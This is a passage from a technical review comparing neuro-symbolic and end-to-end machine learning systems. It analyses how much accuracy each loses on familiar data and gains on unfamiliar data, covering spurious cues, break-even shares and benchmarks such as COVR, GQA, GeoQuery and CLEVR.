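$$\text{cost}=c-a,\qquad \text{gain}=a-c',\qquad \text{break-even share}=\frac{c-a}{c-c'}.$$

Here the cost is 10 points, the gain is 30, and the break-even share is 25%. With that mix of pictures, the color and the shape reading are each right 80% of the time overall. The network is more accurate overall as long as the color is right more than 80% of the time.

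The cost and the gain always add up to $c-c'$, or 40 points here. Improving the shape reading from 80% to 85% therefore lowers the cost by 5 points and raises the gain by the same amount. If the reading became more reliable than the cue, an ideal network would switch to the shape, and both the cost and the gain would disappear.

Real networks don't always switch. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied why models rely on cues even in tasks they could easily learn without them. They traced the problem to geometric and statistical skews that a cue creates in the training data. In such tasks, a neuro-symbolic system that avoids the cue could generalize better to unfamiliar data without losing accuracy on familiar data.

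*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes an experiment very close to this model. Handwritten digits from 0 to 4 get one label and digits from 5 to 9 get another, but a random quarter of the labels are switched, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. The digits are red or green, and the color matches the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test set.

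| Training method | Training colors (%) | Reversed colors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network trained to find a rule that holds in both training sets | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary network, gray-scale pictures | 73.5 | 73.0 |

A network that used only color would score 85% on familiar data and 10% on unfamiliar data, so the ordinary network was relying almost entirely on color. The gray-scale network is 13.9 points less accurate than the ordinary one on familiar data and 55.9 points more accurate on unfamiliar data. Their overall accuracy is equal when about 20% of the data is unfamiliar. All three systems are plain neural networks, so a restricted input or a different training objective was enough to produce this trade-off without symbolic components.

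The trade-off also grows as the cue becomes more reliable. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a classifier trained in the ordinary way relied increasingly on color as that cue's reliability rose from 50% to 98%. Its accuracy on the training data approached 99%, while its accuracy with the color reversed fell to 14%. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% on both.

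A cue can do harm by becoming noisier, even if it doesn't reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove for a simple linear model that adding a spurious feature can lower the error on familiar data and raise it on unfamiliar data. In their model, the spurious feature is the right answer plus noise, and the amount of noise differs between the two kinds of data. As an invented example, suppose that a reliable feature alone predicts a quantity with a mean squared error of 1, and that the spurious feature has a noise variance of 0.25 in training. The best predictor using both features gives the spurious one a weight of 0.8, which cuts the error to 0.2. If the noise variance rises to 9 on unfamiliar data, the same predictor has an error of 5.8.

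The COVR questions about several photographs fit this explanation best among the comparisons of neuro-symbolic and end-to-end systems. The end-to-end models had learned to treat irrelevant photographs as a cue for "no" or "0". On the rearranged counting questions, Zhu and colleagues found that 38% of VisualBERT's answers were 0, although there were six possible answers. The pipeline processed each photograph separately, so it couldn't learn this cue.

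Symbols don't always block a cue, though. The recognizer that Yi and colleagues trained on CLEVR used color to identify shape. A cue can still affect the answer if it influences the symbols, and this can happen when the recognizer processes the whole image.

### What the symbols leave out

An executor works only with what the recognizer passes on. If $\phi(I)$ is the symbolic description of an image $I$, and $y$ is the right answer, then

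$$\max_g P\big(g(\phi(I))=y\big)\;\le\;\max_f P\big(f(I)=y\big).$$

An ideal system that uses only the description can't be more accurate than an ideal system that uses the image. But a trained end-to-end model may fall well short of that ideal, which is why some pipelines outscore end-to-end models even on familiar data.

The description can reduce accuracy by leaving something out or getting something wrong. If it leaves out a spurious cue, as in the color example, the system does worse on familiar data but better on unfamiliar data. If it leaves out something that stays useful, the system does worse on both. The CIFAR-10 experiment of Richards and colleagues fits the second case, since the system that reduced each photograph to a few concepts was less accurate on both clean and corrupted photographs.

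Recognition errors are a separate problem. They account for most of the accuracy lost on GQA and matter even more on COVR. On COVR's counting questions in their original arrangement, the T5 pipeline scored 99.9% with true scene graphs and 49.0% with generated ones. On the rearranged questions, more than 98.5% of its programs matched the correct program exactly, so its low scores came from errors in recognizing what the photographs showed.

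Recognition errors and the loss of useful detail cannot explain a gain on unfamiliar data. Recognizers usually make more errors on unfamiliar images, so a neuro-symbolic system should fall behind there too, as the pipeline did when it moved from GQA to VQA.

### Questions outside the language

A program language or grammar covers only some of the inputs that people produce. NQG, Shaw and colleagues' grammar-based parser, had little more than half the coverage on GeoQuery's TMCD split, which tests new combinations, that it had on the standard split. A restricted language should therefore cause a loss that grows as the data become less familiar, rather than a gain.

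Accuracy can be a misleading measure here because it counts a missing answer as an error. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, point out that declining to answer has value only if the rest of the system can make use of an "unknown". Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a missing answer earns nothing and a wrong answer loses $w$ points. On the TMCD split, NQG was right on 41.1% of the questions and wrong on 2.6%, while T5 was right on 54.3% and wrong on 45.7%. NQG does better when

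$$41.1-2.6w>54.3-45.7w,$$

which means when $w$ is above about 0.31. On the standard split, $w$ would have to be above about 4.4. A user who is moderately averse to wrong answers would thus prefer T5 for familiar questions and NQG for unfamiliar ones, although NQG has lower accuracy on both. (T5 could also decline to answer when it is unsure, which would narrow the difference.)

Restricting a language can also help generalization by excluding many wrong rules that happen to fit the training data, but only if the right rule is still in the language. Rocha and colleagues used a search program to look for a formula that fitted samples of $\sin(x^2+y^2)$. The program found the exact formula when the available operations included sine, but returned a wrong one when they did not.

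### Operations that work at any size

Adding numbers column by column works for twenty digits as well as for two. Rocha and colleagues build a general criterion on this kind of observation. According to them, a system generalizes to an input outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses for that input is "structurally equivalent" to the process that generated the data. In the case of addition, if $v(s)$ is the number that a string of digits $s$ stands for, and $\oplus$ is the column method, then

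$$v(s\oplus t)=v(s)+v(t)$$

for all strings $s$ and $t$, whether or not they occurred in training. A network fitted to examples of sums only has to satisfy this equation approximately, and only for strings like those in the examples.

Their simplest example is a network that learns to square numbers between −3 and 3. A network with ReLU units, a common type, can produce only straight segments. A segment of width $h$ that meets the curve at both ends is off by at most $h^2/4$, or 0.0025 for a width of 0.1. Beyond 3, the network extends its last segment, which roughly follows $6x-9$, so it would return about 27 for $x=6$ instead of 36. A network with GELU units, which are common in language models, returned about 1,100 for $x=200$ instead of 40,000.

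The same kind of ReLU network can learn the absolute value $|x|$ and extrapolate it almost perfectly, because the graph of $|x|$ is two straight lines. Rocha and colleagues treat this as a control. The network can extrapolate when it can represent the right function and the training data cover all of that function's corners.

The criterion is whether a system is exact, not whether it is symbolic or neural. A correct calculation with probabilities is exact even though its results are not whole numbers. Rounding a network's output to "yes" or "no" doesn't make the network exact. Training can be approximate as long as the finished system runs an exact rule. For example, differentiable inductive logic programming uses gradients to search for a rule, then extracts the rule and discards the network. In one experiment, it trained on the integers 0 to 6 and learned a program that worked on integers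 of any size.

Rocha and colleagues add that, in a system with several parts, the limits of every fitted component used to compute a result also apply to that result. A pipeline with an exact executor therefore still has the limits of its recognizer. Scallop's errors on corrupted digits are consistent with this.

When a system chains several fitted steps, their errors can grow. If step $k$ adds an error of at most $\varepsilon_k$ and multiplies any incoming error by at most $L_k$, then the error after $k$ steps satisfies $e_k\le \varepsilon_k+L_ke_{k-1}$. Applying this repeatedly gives

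$$e_n\le\sum_{k=1}^{n}\varepsilon_k\prod_{j=k+1}^{n}L_j.$$

If each step adds an error of 0.0001 and multiplies the error from earlier steps by 1.5, the total after 20 steps can reach 0.66. With a multiplier of 1, it can reach only 0.002, so long chains are not always a problem. Exact steps add no error, but they can still magnify errors from earlier steps.

This bound has been proved, but Rocha and colleagues say that the criterion is "not a theorem" and defend it as the best account of the known successes and failures. Its analysis of numerical extrapolation applies to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization, which excludes most classifiers. Its analysis of relations applies to networks that store a separate learned vector for each person or object. The criterion also assumes that the system receives a correctly encoded problem.

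The criterion also has trouble explaining accuracy. Rocha and colleagues class Logic Tensor Networks as inexact, yet the version built by Shahid and Rothe solved most of its puzzles with digits that were not in its training data. One of the vision-language models that Chen and colleagues trained on pictures of three objects was also highly accurate on pictures of seven, without any explicit rule. Rocha and colleagues anticipate such cases. They say that high accuracy on a particular test is not exactness, and that a real counterexample would have to match the right rule exactly, even on test data chosen to make the model fail. This is consistent, but it makes "generalizes" mean nearly the same as "is exact", so the criterion can't predict how large a gain in accuracy will be.

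The narrower claim, that an exact rule applies unchanged to larger problems, has better support. It fits NQG's perfect score on SCAN's longer commands and the robot planner's success with a fourth block. It predicts better generalization with no loss of accuracy on familiar data, where a correct exact rule should do at least as well as an end-to-end model. But running a rule exactly does not help if the rule is wrong. LEAPS's programs for the TopOff task ran exactly as written on the larger grid and still did much worse there.

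### A less specialized solution

A neuro-symbolic system may also generalize better because its training worked less well. Searching for a program is hard, and a search that stops early may return a simple solution that isn't closely fitted to the training data. That solution would score lower on familiar data but might generalize better. The driving programs of Verma and colleagues fit this description, and a network trained with a more cautious reward had much of the same advantage.

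Teney and colleagues found the same kind of trade-off in networks that differed mainly in how long they had trained. They used Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for tumor detection in which the unfamiliar images come from a hospital absent from training. They retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data for each. For nearly all the networks, the versions that were more accurate on the familiar hospitals were less accurate on the new one. The differences on familiar images were small, but the pattern became obvious when the team added 24,000 classifiers trained to rely on different features.

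Weak training doesn't reliably produce a gain, though. In the parking task of Rajabpour and colleagues, the state machines succeeded far less often on average than the networks with familiar gaps, so their search had evidently worked much less well. With narrower gaps, they still succeeded slightly less often on average.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to large networks, and tested each on familiar and unfamiliar images. On most of the datasets they examined, the models that did better on the familiar images almost always did better on the unfamiliar ones too. If less specialized models usually generalized better, the models that did best on familiar images would have tended to do worse on unfamiliar ones.

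Accuracy on unfamiliar data rises almost in a straight line with accuracy on familiar data after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variation for models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a new collection of similar photographs, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Stopping training early, using less data or changing the optimizer moved a model along the line but not above it. This suggests that a merely undertrained system would lose accuracy on both kinds of data.

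Miller and colleagues offer a theory for a simple case. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions. On unfamiliar data, the distance between the clouds changes by a factor $\alpha$, their spread changes by a factor $\gamma$, and their centers also shift in a random direction. If $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation, a linear classifier satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{unfamiliar accuracy})\approx\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar accuracy}).$$

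With $\alpha/\gamma=0.7$, a classifier that scores 95% on familiar data should score about 88% on unfamiliar data, and one that scores 90% should score about 82%. The random shift has little effect because, in a high-dimensional space, it is almost at right angles to whatever direction the classifier uses.

The theory assumes that the shift is independent of what the classifier learned. A change that reverses a cue the classifier relies on violates this assumption, and Miller and colleagues note that the relationship may not hold if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the models. Many tests of neuro-symbolic systems use shifts of this kind. Researchers swapped CLEVR's palettes and replaced the objects in GQA's questions to test whether models relied on cues.

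Zhu and colleagues cited the work of Miller and colleagues as a reason to expect the two kinds of system to generalize similarly. The systems' scores on GQA's swapped-object questions allow a rough test of this. A probit line through the three end-to-end models predicts that a model with the T5 pipeline's 74.3% on the original questions would score about 59% on the swapped ones. The pipeline scored 74.1%, about 15 points more. Being a weaker model can't explain that difference. Three models are very few for fitting a line, and if some of them had trained on the original questions, the true difference is smaller. On the move from GQA to VQA, the pipeline did far worse than expected from its accuracy on GQA.

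Pretrained models can also depart from the line. Miller and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and tested them on CIFAR-10 without further training. The two accuracies were closer together than for models trained on CIFAR-10. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the pretrained networks returned to the usual line. A model that has never trained on a dataset can't have learned cues specific to it. This probably also helps explain why the prompted recognizers of Stein and colleagues lost less accuracy under noise than the trained ones.

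### When the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% on the new one. On CIFAR-10 pictures with added Gaussian noise, the line accounted for only 44% of the variation in accuracy.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed inverse relationships because of how they chose their models. Researchers often train every network for the same length of time or keep the version with the best in-domain score. Either practice discards less specialized versions that might have done best on unfamiliar data. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the inverse pattern on Camelyon17 disappeared. They also found inverse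 relationships of varying strength on four of five other datasets.

When researchers compare a neuro-symbolic system with an end-to-end model selected by its in-domain accuracy, they may pick a version of the model that depends unusually heavily on cues. That would increase both the neuro-symbolic system's loss of accuracy on familiar data and its gain on unfamiliar data. A fairer comparison would include earlier versions of the same network. But the trade-off isn't inevitable. Teney and colleagues note that the best methods for Camelyon17 add knowledge about the task and are more accurate than the classifiers in their own study on data from both familiar and unfamiliar hospitals.

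One explanation is that the size of the shift between familiar and unfamiliar data determines how accuracy on one relates to accuracy on the other. Under a small shift, most useful features stay useful, and the two accuracies rise together. Under a larger shift, more features become misleading, and the relationship weakens or reverses. Under an extreme shift, nothing the models learned carries over. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, emphasize the kind of shift more than its size. They derive conditions under which a test can reveal reliance on spurious cues, and show that the strong positive relationship between the two accuracies disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked still showed that relationship, so those benchmarks are poor tests of whether avoiding spurious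 cues helps.

A positive overall trend can also hide groups of cases with the opposite trend. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded which test examples each of hundreds or thousands of models got right, then searched for large subsets on which models with higher in-domain accuracy did worse. For chest X-rays from an unfamiliar source, the correlation between in-domain accuracy and accuracy on the X-rays was 0.86 across all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. In a collection of sketches, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation contained only about 6% of the images.

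A search for subsets with negative correlations can be expected to find some, so their existence is not surprising. The researchers partly addressed this by using one group of models to choose each subset and another to measure the correlation. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and subsets of the hardest images had only a weak one. People can also make sense of some of the selected subsets. In wildlife photographs, these included partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures, while the excluded images resembled the daylight pictures used in training. The result doesn't establish how often new images would fall into such a subset, but it means that a positive average correlation is weak evidence that cues are harmless.

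### Which explanations predict both

| Explanation | Predicts a cost? | Predicts a gain? | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The symbols exclude a spurious cue | Yes, if the cue beats the true feature | Yes, if the cue fails | Hide the cue from the end-to-end model too |
| The symbols contain errors or omit useful details | Yes | No | Supply correct or richer symbols |
| The language can't express some inputs | Yes | No | Let a network answer those inputs |
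| Exact operations apply at any size | No | Yes, on larger or recombined problems | Replace only the executor with a network |
| Weaker optimization gives a less specialized solution | Yes | Only if specialization becomes harmful | Compare with networks of equal in-domain accuracy |

Only the first and last explanations can account for the whole pattern, and neither depends on symbols. The gray-scale network is an example of the first, and the partly trained classifiers of Teney and colleagues are an example of the last. The two are related, because a model whose training ends early may not yet rely fully on a cue.

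The other three can produce the pattern together. A system with an imperfect recognizer and an exact executor will often lose accuracy on small, familiar problems and gain it on large ones. The neuro-symbolic system of Chen and colleagues did this on pictures of colored shapes. When they trained its recognizer, the loss disappeared but the gain remained. But in the colored-digit experiment, no recognizer could remove the loss, because the randomly switched labels limit any system that ignores color to about 75% accuracy.

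The experiments in the right-hand column are still uncommon. Zhu and colleagues supplied true scene graphs, and Shaw and colleagues used T5 for inputs their grammar could not handle. Rajabpour and colleagues gave networks the same few observations that the programs used, and much of the programs' advantage in Karel disappeared. In many other comparisons, the two systems differ in inputs, pretraining, supervision and optimization all at once, so a measured gain can't be attributed to exact rules alone.

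## When the trade-off shrinks or reverses

Someone choosing between two systems needs to know how much accuracy one loses on familiar data and gains on unfamiliar data, whatever the cause. Both amounts vary widely. In the table below, the break-even share ranges from 1% to 95%, and about half of the rows have none.

The figures for COVR, the GQA object swaps and the move to VQA come from Zhu and colleagues; those for GeoQuery come from Shaw and colleagues; those for the robot's tower come from Duggan and colleagues; and those for parking come from Rajabpour and colleagues. The other rows use results from earlier sections. "Always" means that the neuro-symbolic system is ahead at every mix that includes unfamiliar cases, and "never" means that it is ahead at none of them.

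| Task | Kind of shift | Cost (points) | Gain (points) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Tower of Hanoi, three to four blocks | Greater size | −61.0 | 78.0 | Always |
| School word problems, much larger numbers | Greater size | About −6 | About 40 | Always |
| Counting 3s and 4s in corrupted images | Changed appearance | −1.0 | 14.9 | Always |
| GeoQuery TMCD, grammar with T5 as fallback | New combinations | 0.0 | 2.3 | Always |
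| COVR, choosing between two objects | New combinations | 0.6 | 44.6 | 1% |
| Locating objects, photographs to game images | Changed appearance | 4.5 | 62.7 | 7% |
| Colored shapes, three to seven | Greater size | 4.0 | 34.4 | 10% |
| COVR yes/no, one relevant photograph at a time | New combinations | 2.7 | 15.1 | 15% |
| Robot tabletop tasks, one step to several | Greater length | 12.5 | 42.5 | 23% |
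| GQA, object swapped, true scene graphs | Small edit | 4.0 | 11.7 | 25% |
| COVR counting, one relevant photograph at a time | New combinations | 6.8 | 4.4 | 61% |
| GQA to Open Images | Different dataset | 6.6 | 2.0 | 77% |
| Planning problems, names scrambled | Changed appearance | 3.1 | 0.8 | 79% |
| GQA, object swapped | Small edit | 14.8 | 0.8 | 95% |
| Parking, tighter gaps | Greater length | 60.0 | −2.0 | Never |
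| CIFAR-10 photographs, corrupted | Changed appearance | 5.7 | −3.9 | Never |
| GeoQuery TMCD, grammar alone | New combinations | 16.1 | −13.2 | Never |
| COVR yes/no, "no less than" | Small edit | 12.5 | −18.4 | Never |
| COVR, do all objects share an attribute? | New combinations | 6.4 | −26.4 | Never |
| GQA to VQA, open questions | Different dataset | 21.7 | −70.4 | Never |
| CLEVR, swapped palettes | New combinations | −1.5 | −14.9 | Ahead only below 9% |

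These are the comparisons researchers happened to run, so counting wins would mean little.

Because the cost and the gain add up to the difference between the two systems' drops in accuracy,

$$\text{break-even share}=\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{end-to-end drop}-\text{neuro-symbolic drop}}.$$

On GQA, VinVL scored 14.8 points higher than the pipeline before the object swaps. The swaps lowered VinVL's score by 15.8 points and the pipeline's by 0.2, which left the pipeline 0.8 points ahead.

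The formula also shows how close a system came to being useful. In the parking task, the state machines dropped 58 points less than the networks but started 60 points behind, so they just missed having a break-even share. NQG, the grammar-based parser, dropped 2.9 points less than T5 but started 16.1 points behind. Part of the drop for both NQG and T5 comes from the smaller training set, since GeoQuery's standard split has 600 training questions and its TMCD split has 440. The state machines and NQG could become useful if they were more accurate on familiar data and that gain carried over to unfamiliar data. The pipeline that moved from GQA to VQA has a different problem, because it dropped 49 points more than LXMERT.

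The break-even share also depends on which end-to-end model is used for comparison. For COVR's yes/no questions, it falls from 15% to 6% if VisualBERT replaces ViLBERT. For NePTune, it is 1% against Florence-2 and 7% against NePTune's own vision-language model, even though NePTune gained far less over Florence-2 on game images. The share is lower because Florence-2 was only 0.1 points ahead on photographs.

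### Cases without a row

Some of the best-known results don't fit the table. The results for the 2018 driving programs are lap times and crashes, not accuracies. On SCAN's length split, NQG scored 85.6 points higher than T5, but Shaw and colleagues didn't report results on an ordinary split, so any loss of accuracy on familiar data can't be calculated. Liu and colleagues' results on handwritten addition also lack an ordinary split.

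Stein and colleagues compared two neuro-symbolic systems in their noise tests. The network failed on wide-corridor mazes of the size it was trained on. All of ARC's test puzzles are unfamiliar.

The table could include rows for Karel, but they would contradict each other. On the staircase task, the programs score the full 1.00 higher than a network that sees the whole grid, but no higher than a plain network with the same local view as the programs.

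### Whether the shift reaches the recognizer

A recognizer that can already name shapes and colors needs no new ability to handle a picture of seven colored shapes. Only the reasoning problem is larger, and the neuro-symbolic system gained 34.4 points on this test. Fog and blur on CIFAR-10 photographs make recognition harder without changing the rules, and there the neuro-symbolic system still trailed the end-to-end model.

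The kind of shift doesn't determine whether a neuro-symbolic model gains, though. Programs gained 62.7 points in the move from photographs to game images, even though the appearance of everything changed, because the pretrained vision model could still answer small questions about one box at a time. Parking showed no average gain, even though it has no images to misread and a longer maneuver should suit a machine that repeats a pattern.

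None of the rows covers a change in the rules themselves, which Marra and colleagues would like researchers to test. The robot's planner learned that a larger block never goes on a smaller one. In a game with the opposite rule, its plans would keep breaking that rule until someone gave it new demonstrations or edited the PDDL.

### Whether the language covers the new cases

Zhu and colleagues achieved the 44.6-point gain on choosing between two objects only because they redesigned COVR's program language. But when yes/no questions replaced "at least" with "no less than", a phrase missing from the parser's training data, the version with BART as its parser went from 12.5 points behind VisualBERT to 18.4 behind.

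Even when the language can express the right program, the parser may not write it. The redesigned language can also express "Do all these objects share an attribute?", but the parser usually wrote a different program, and the pipeline finished 26.4 points behind. The 1% share for choosing between two objects is also less useful than it looks, because both systems in that row did worse on the new questions than a model trained on such questions without the pictures.

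NQG's grammar also can't represent that two phrases have similar meanings, or that `intersection(a, b)` and `intersection(b, a)` are the same query. Shaw and colleagues expect that adding such relations would make learning and parsing harder to scale. Falling back on T5 turned the 13.2-point loss into a 2.3-point gain without extending the grammar.

In 2025, Stein and colleagues argued that the main difficulty had become deciding which symbols and which program a question needs, rather than identifying the symbols. They showed ChatGPT writing incorrect code for a CLEVR question and warned that generated programs could do worse than direct answers on such tasks. Models now write much better code, but a program written for one question still has to match what the questioner meant.

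### How often the symbols are right

Using true scene graphs cut the break-even share for GQA's object swaps from 95% to 25%, because better perception raised the neuro-symbolic model's accuracy on ordinary questions. Its deficit on those questions fell from 14.8 points to 4.0, while the difference between the two models' drops in accuracy hardly changed, going from 15.6 points to 15.7.

In robotics, unreliable movement has a similar effect to unreliable perception. Lorang and colleagues, whose method Duggan and colleagues used, report that their system failed only when a movement skill didn't have its expected effect, never because of a reasoning error.

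However, a recognizer's accuracy on familiar data can be a poor guide to its reliability on new data, as CLEVR's swapped palettes showed. Reliability on the new data matters more, but it is usually unknown when someone chooses a system.

Translation into a formal language can fail as badly as perception. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) compares language models that solve Sokoban corridor puzzles directly with the same models translating the puzzles into PDDL, a formal planning language, for a planner to solve. The formal route helped the models that did badly on their own, raising GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13% to 34% and GPT-5's from 34% to 40%. But it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20%. The planner's ability doesn't depend on which model writes its input, so the losses presumably arose in the translation.

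### Unequal information and rewards

The largest advantage in the table, in the robot tower row, is one of the hardest to interpret because the neuro-symbolic system received labeled links between arrangements of blocks and π0 did not. When researchers removed such differences, the neuro-symbolic advantage sometimes disappeared, as it did on Karel's staircase task.

Using the same reward for both methods can still favor one of them. Rajabpour and colleagues argue that networks are more sensitive to the reward function because they usually optimize it better than a search for programs does. If the reward favors reckless driving, the method that optimizes it better will drive more recklessly. A fair comparison would therefore test both methods with several rewards and report the whole range of results, which nobody has done for the driving programs.

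Neuro-symbolic systems can keep their advantage when methods are compared on equal terms. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) describes a system that uses a vision-language model to turn images into symbolic facts, then searches for a plan. It compares this search, within one framework, with direct planning by a vision-language model and with search guided by such a model. Symbolic search beat direct planning by a wide margin in every domain, including block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi and kitchen tasks.

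### What the network has already trained on

A network with broad enough training may gain little from an explicit procedure. On planning problems, the best planner was far ahead of GPT-4.1 but slightly behind Gemini 3.1 Pro. With scrambled names, the planner led Gemini by less than one point.

Even with broad pretraining, InternVL2.5 could not find objects in game images by itself, and the newer robot models could not solve a tower puzzle that took more moves than the ones they had trained on.

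It also isn't obvious what makes training broad in the relevant sense. On open questions, LXMERT lost less accuracy moving from GQA to VQA than from VQA to GQA, although one might expect VQA to be the better preparation because people wrote its questions, while templates produced GQA's. Trained on GQA, LXMERT scored 81.8% on GQA and 78.7% on VQA. Trained on VQA, it scored 90.0% on VQA and 66.2% on GQA, still above the 60.1% that the pipeline scored on GQA after training on GQA itself. These datasets differ in too many ways to show which aspect of the training mattered, but an artificial task allows more control.

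### Networks that learn to use roles

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on patterns of arbitrary tokens. Each input has three tokens that follow a rule, ABA or ABB, and then two new tokens. The network has to add a third token that follows the same rule. After "cat dog cat, sun moon", the answer is "sun", and after "cat dog dog, sun moon", it is "moon".

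The main network was a transformer with the design of GPT-2 Small and about 90 million parameters. Three of its attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, linked the third token to whichever earlier token matched it. The heads' output depended on the rule and hardly on the particular tokens, so the network had learned something that works like the variables A and B.

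To check that the network used this information, Li and Webb changed it. They averaged the network's internal activity at the third token over many ABA inputs ($\hat e_{A}$) and many ABB inputs ($\hat e_{B}$). Then, on a new ABA input, they replaced the activity $z$ at that position with

$$z-\hat e_{A}+\hat e_{B}$$

in every layer, leaving the tokens as they were. If the network relies on roles, it should now answer as though the rule were ABB. The flip rate is the share of inputs on which it does.

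| Change in the training data | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 200 examples, then 100,000 | Near 0, then 100 |
| Vocabulary of 50 tokens, then 100, then 500 or more | 0, then 5, then close to 100 |
| Two rules, then ten, with 100 tokens | 5, then 95 |
| Every token tied to one role, then none | Near 0, then 98 |

The condition in the last row creates a spurious cue. Suppose "cat" is always used as A in training. Whenever the third token is "cat", the rule must be ABA, so the network can answer without comparing tokens. Li and Webb then reversed the roles in the test, so that "cat" was used only as B. A network that relies on the association from training picks the wrong rule, while one that compares the tokens is unaffected.

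With 100 tokens, two rules and every token tied to a role, the networks were almost perfect on familiar data but failed the reversed test. With a larger vocabulary, they passed it no matter how many tokens were tied to roles. This is probably because the networks have to learn each token's association with a role separately, whereas a single comparison works for all tokens. The training set had five million inputs with four different tokens in each, so each token appeared about 200,000 times when the vocabulary was 100 tokens but only about 2,000 times when it was 10,000.

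The flip rates are not fully consistent with the results of the reversed test. The 98% flip rate with untied tokens suggests that those networks had a large vocabulary, since the rate was only 5% for networks with 100 tokens and two rules. Yet their flip rate fell to almost zero when every token was tied, a condition in which large-vocabulary networks passed the reversed test. Timing may explain this, because Li and Webb measured these flip rates when a network first reached 95% accuracy, and they found that networks with small vocabularies developed the role mechanism much later if training continued. If it doesn't, some networks must have passed the test in a way that the flip rate doesn't detect.

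Li and Webb also removed features of the transformer that seem useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at 90% to 100%. A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, reached 100% in all five runs, though it took about 40,000 training steps to reach top accuracy instead of 20,000. They conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the primary driver. The altered transformers give limited support for this conclusion, because Li and Webb tested them only with 10,000 tokens, where the data were already varied enough. The perceptron is better evidence, since its results depended on vocabulary and tied tokens in much the same way as the transformer's.

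A second task was to identify the attribute that belonged to a given name. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" is "tall". The flip rate was 23% with five tokens and close to 100% with larger vocabularies. Tying every token to one role lowered the flip rate from 100% to 44%, a much smaller effect than in the first task.

### From artificial patterns to larger models

Yang and colleagues had found heads of this kind in pretrained language models in 2025, along with others that apply a rule to the roles and turn the result back into tokens. Li and Webb's networks developed only the heads that infer the rule. Li and Webb suspect that the other heads develop only when the rules are more varied, but they haven't tested this. They also cite a 2025 study by Uselis and colleagues, who found that vision models handle new combinations better when their training covers more of the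 possible combinations.

Semantic parsing shows signs of the same effect. On GeoQuery's TMCD split, 53% of T5's errors were on questions whose correct query contained a symbol that appeared in only one training example. Extra training examples generated by CSL later made T5 more accurate.

Tong's results with new maps and longer paths suggest that variety along one dimension may not help along another. Li and Webb's test inputs had the same length and vocabulary as the training inputs, so their results don't show whether the role mechanism would work for longer patterns or for a token not seen in training.

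### Symbols without an executor

Li and Webb's networks are end-to-end if the criterion is where the answer comes from, since no separate procedure computes anything. But they clearly can't be called symbol-free. The two kinds of system therefore differ in whether their procedures are explicit or learned, and a learned procedure may or may not use something like variables, depending on its training data.

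Each gain in the table of costs and gains therefore describes a particular network with a particular training set, and it can go out of date when someone trains the network on more varied data. The reversed-role test, which is not in the table, shows why. A program that checks whether the third token equals the first would be right every time. Compared with a network trained on 100 tokens, all tied to roles, the program would be barely more accurate on familiar data but much more accurate on unfamiliar data. Compared with a network trained the same way on 10,000 tokens, it would have almost no advantage on unfamiliar data, even though the task, the rule and the architecture are the same.

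The explicit program keeps some advantages that accuracy doesn't measure. It works for any token, including new ones, and people can read it. A programmer can switch it from one rule to the other by changing one line. Li and Webb made the same switch inside a network, but they needed 1,000 sample inputs for each rule to work out what to add, and they had to know in advance which two rules the network had learned.
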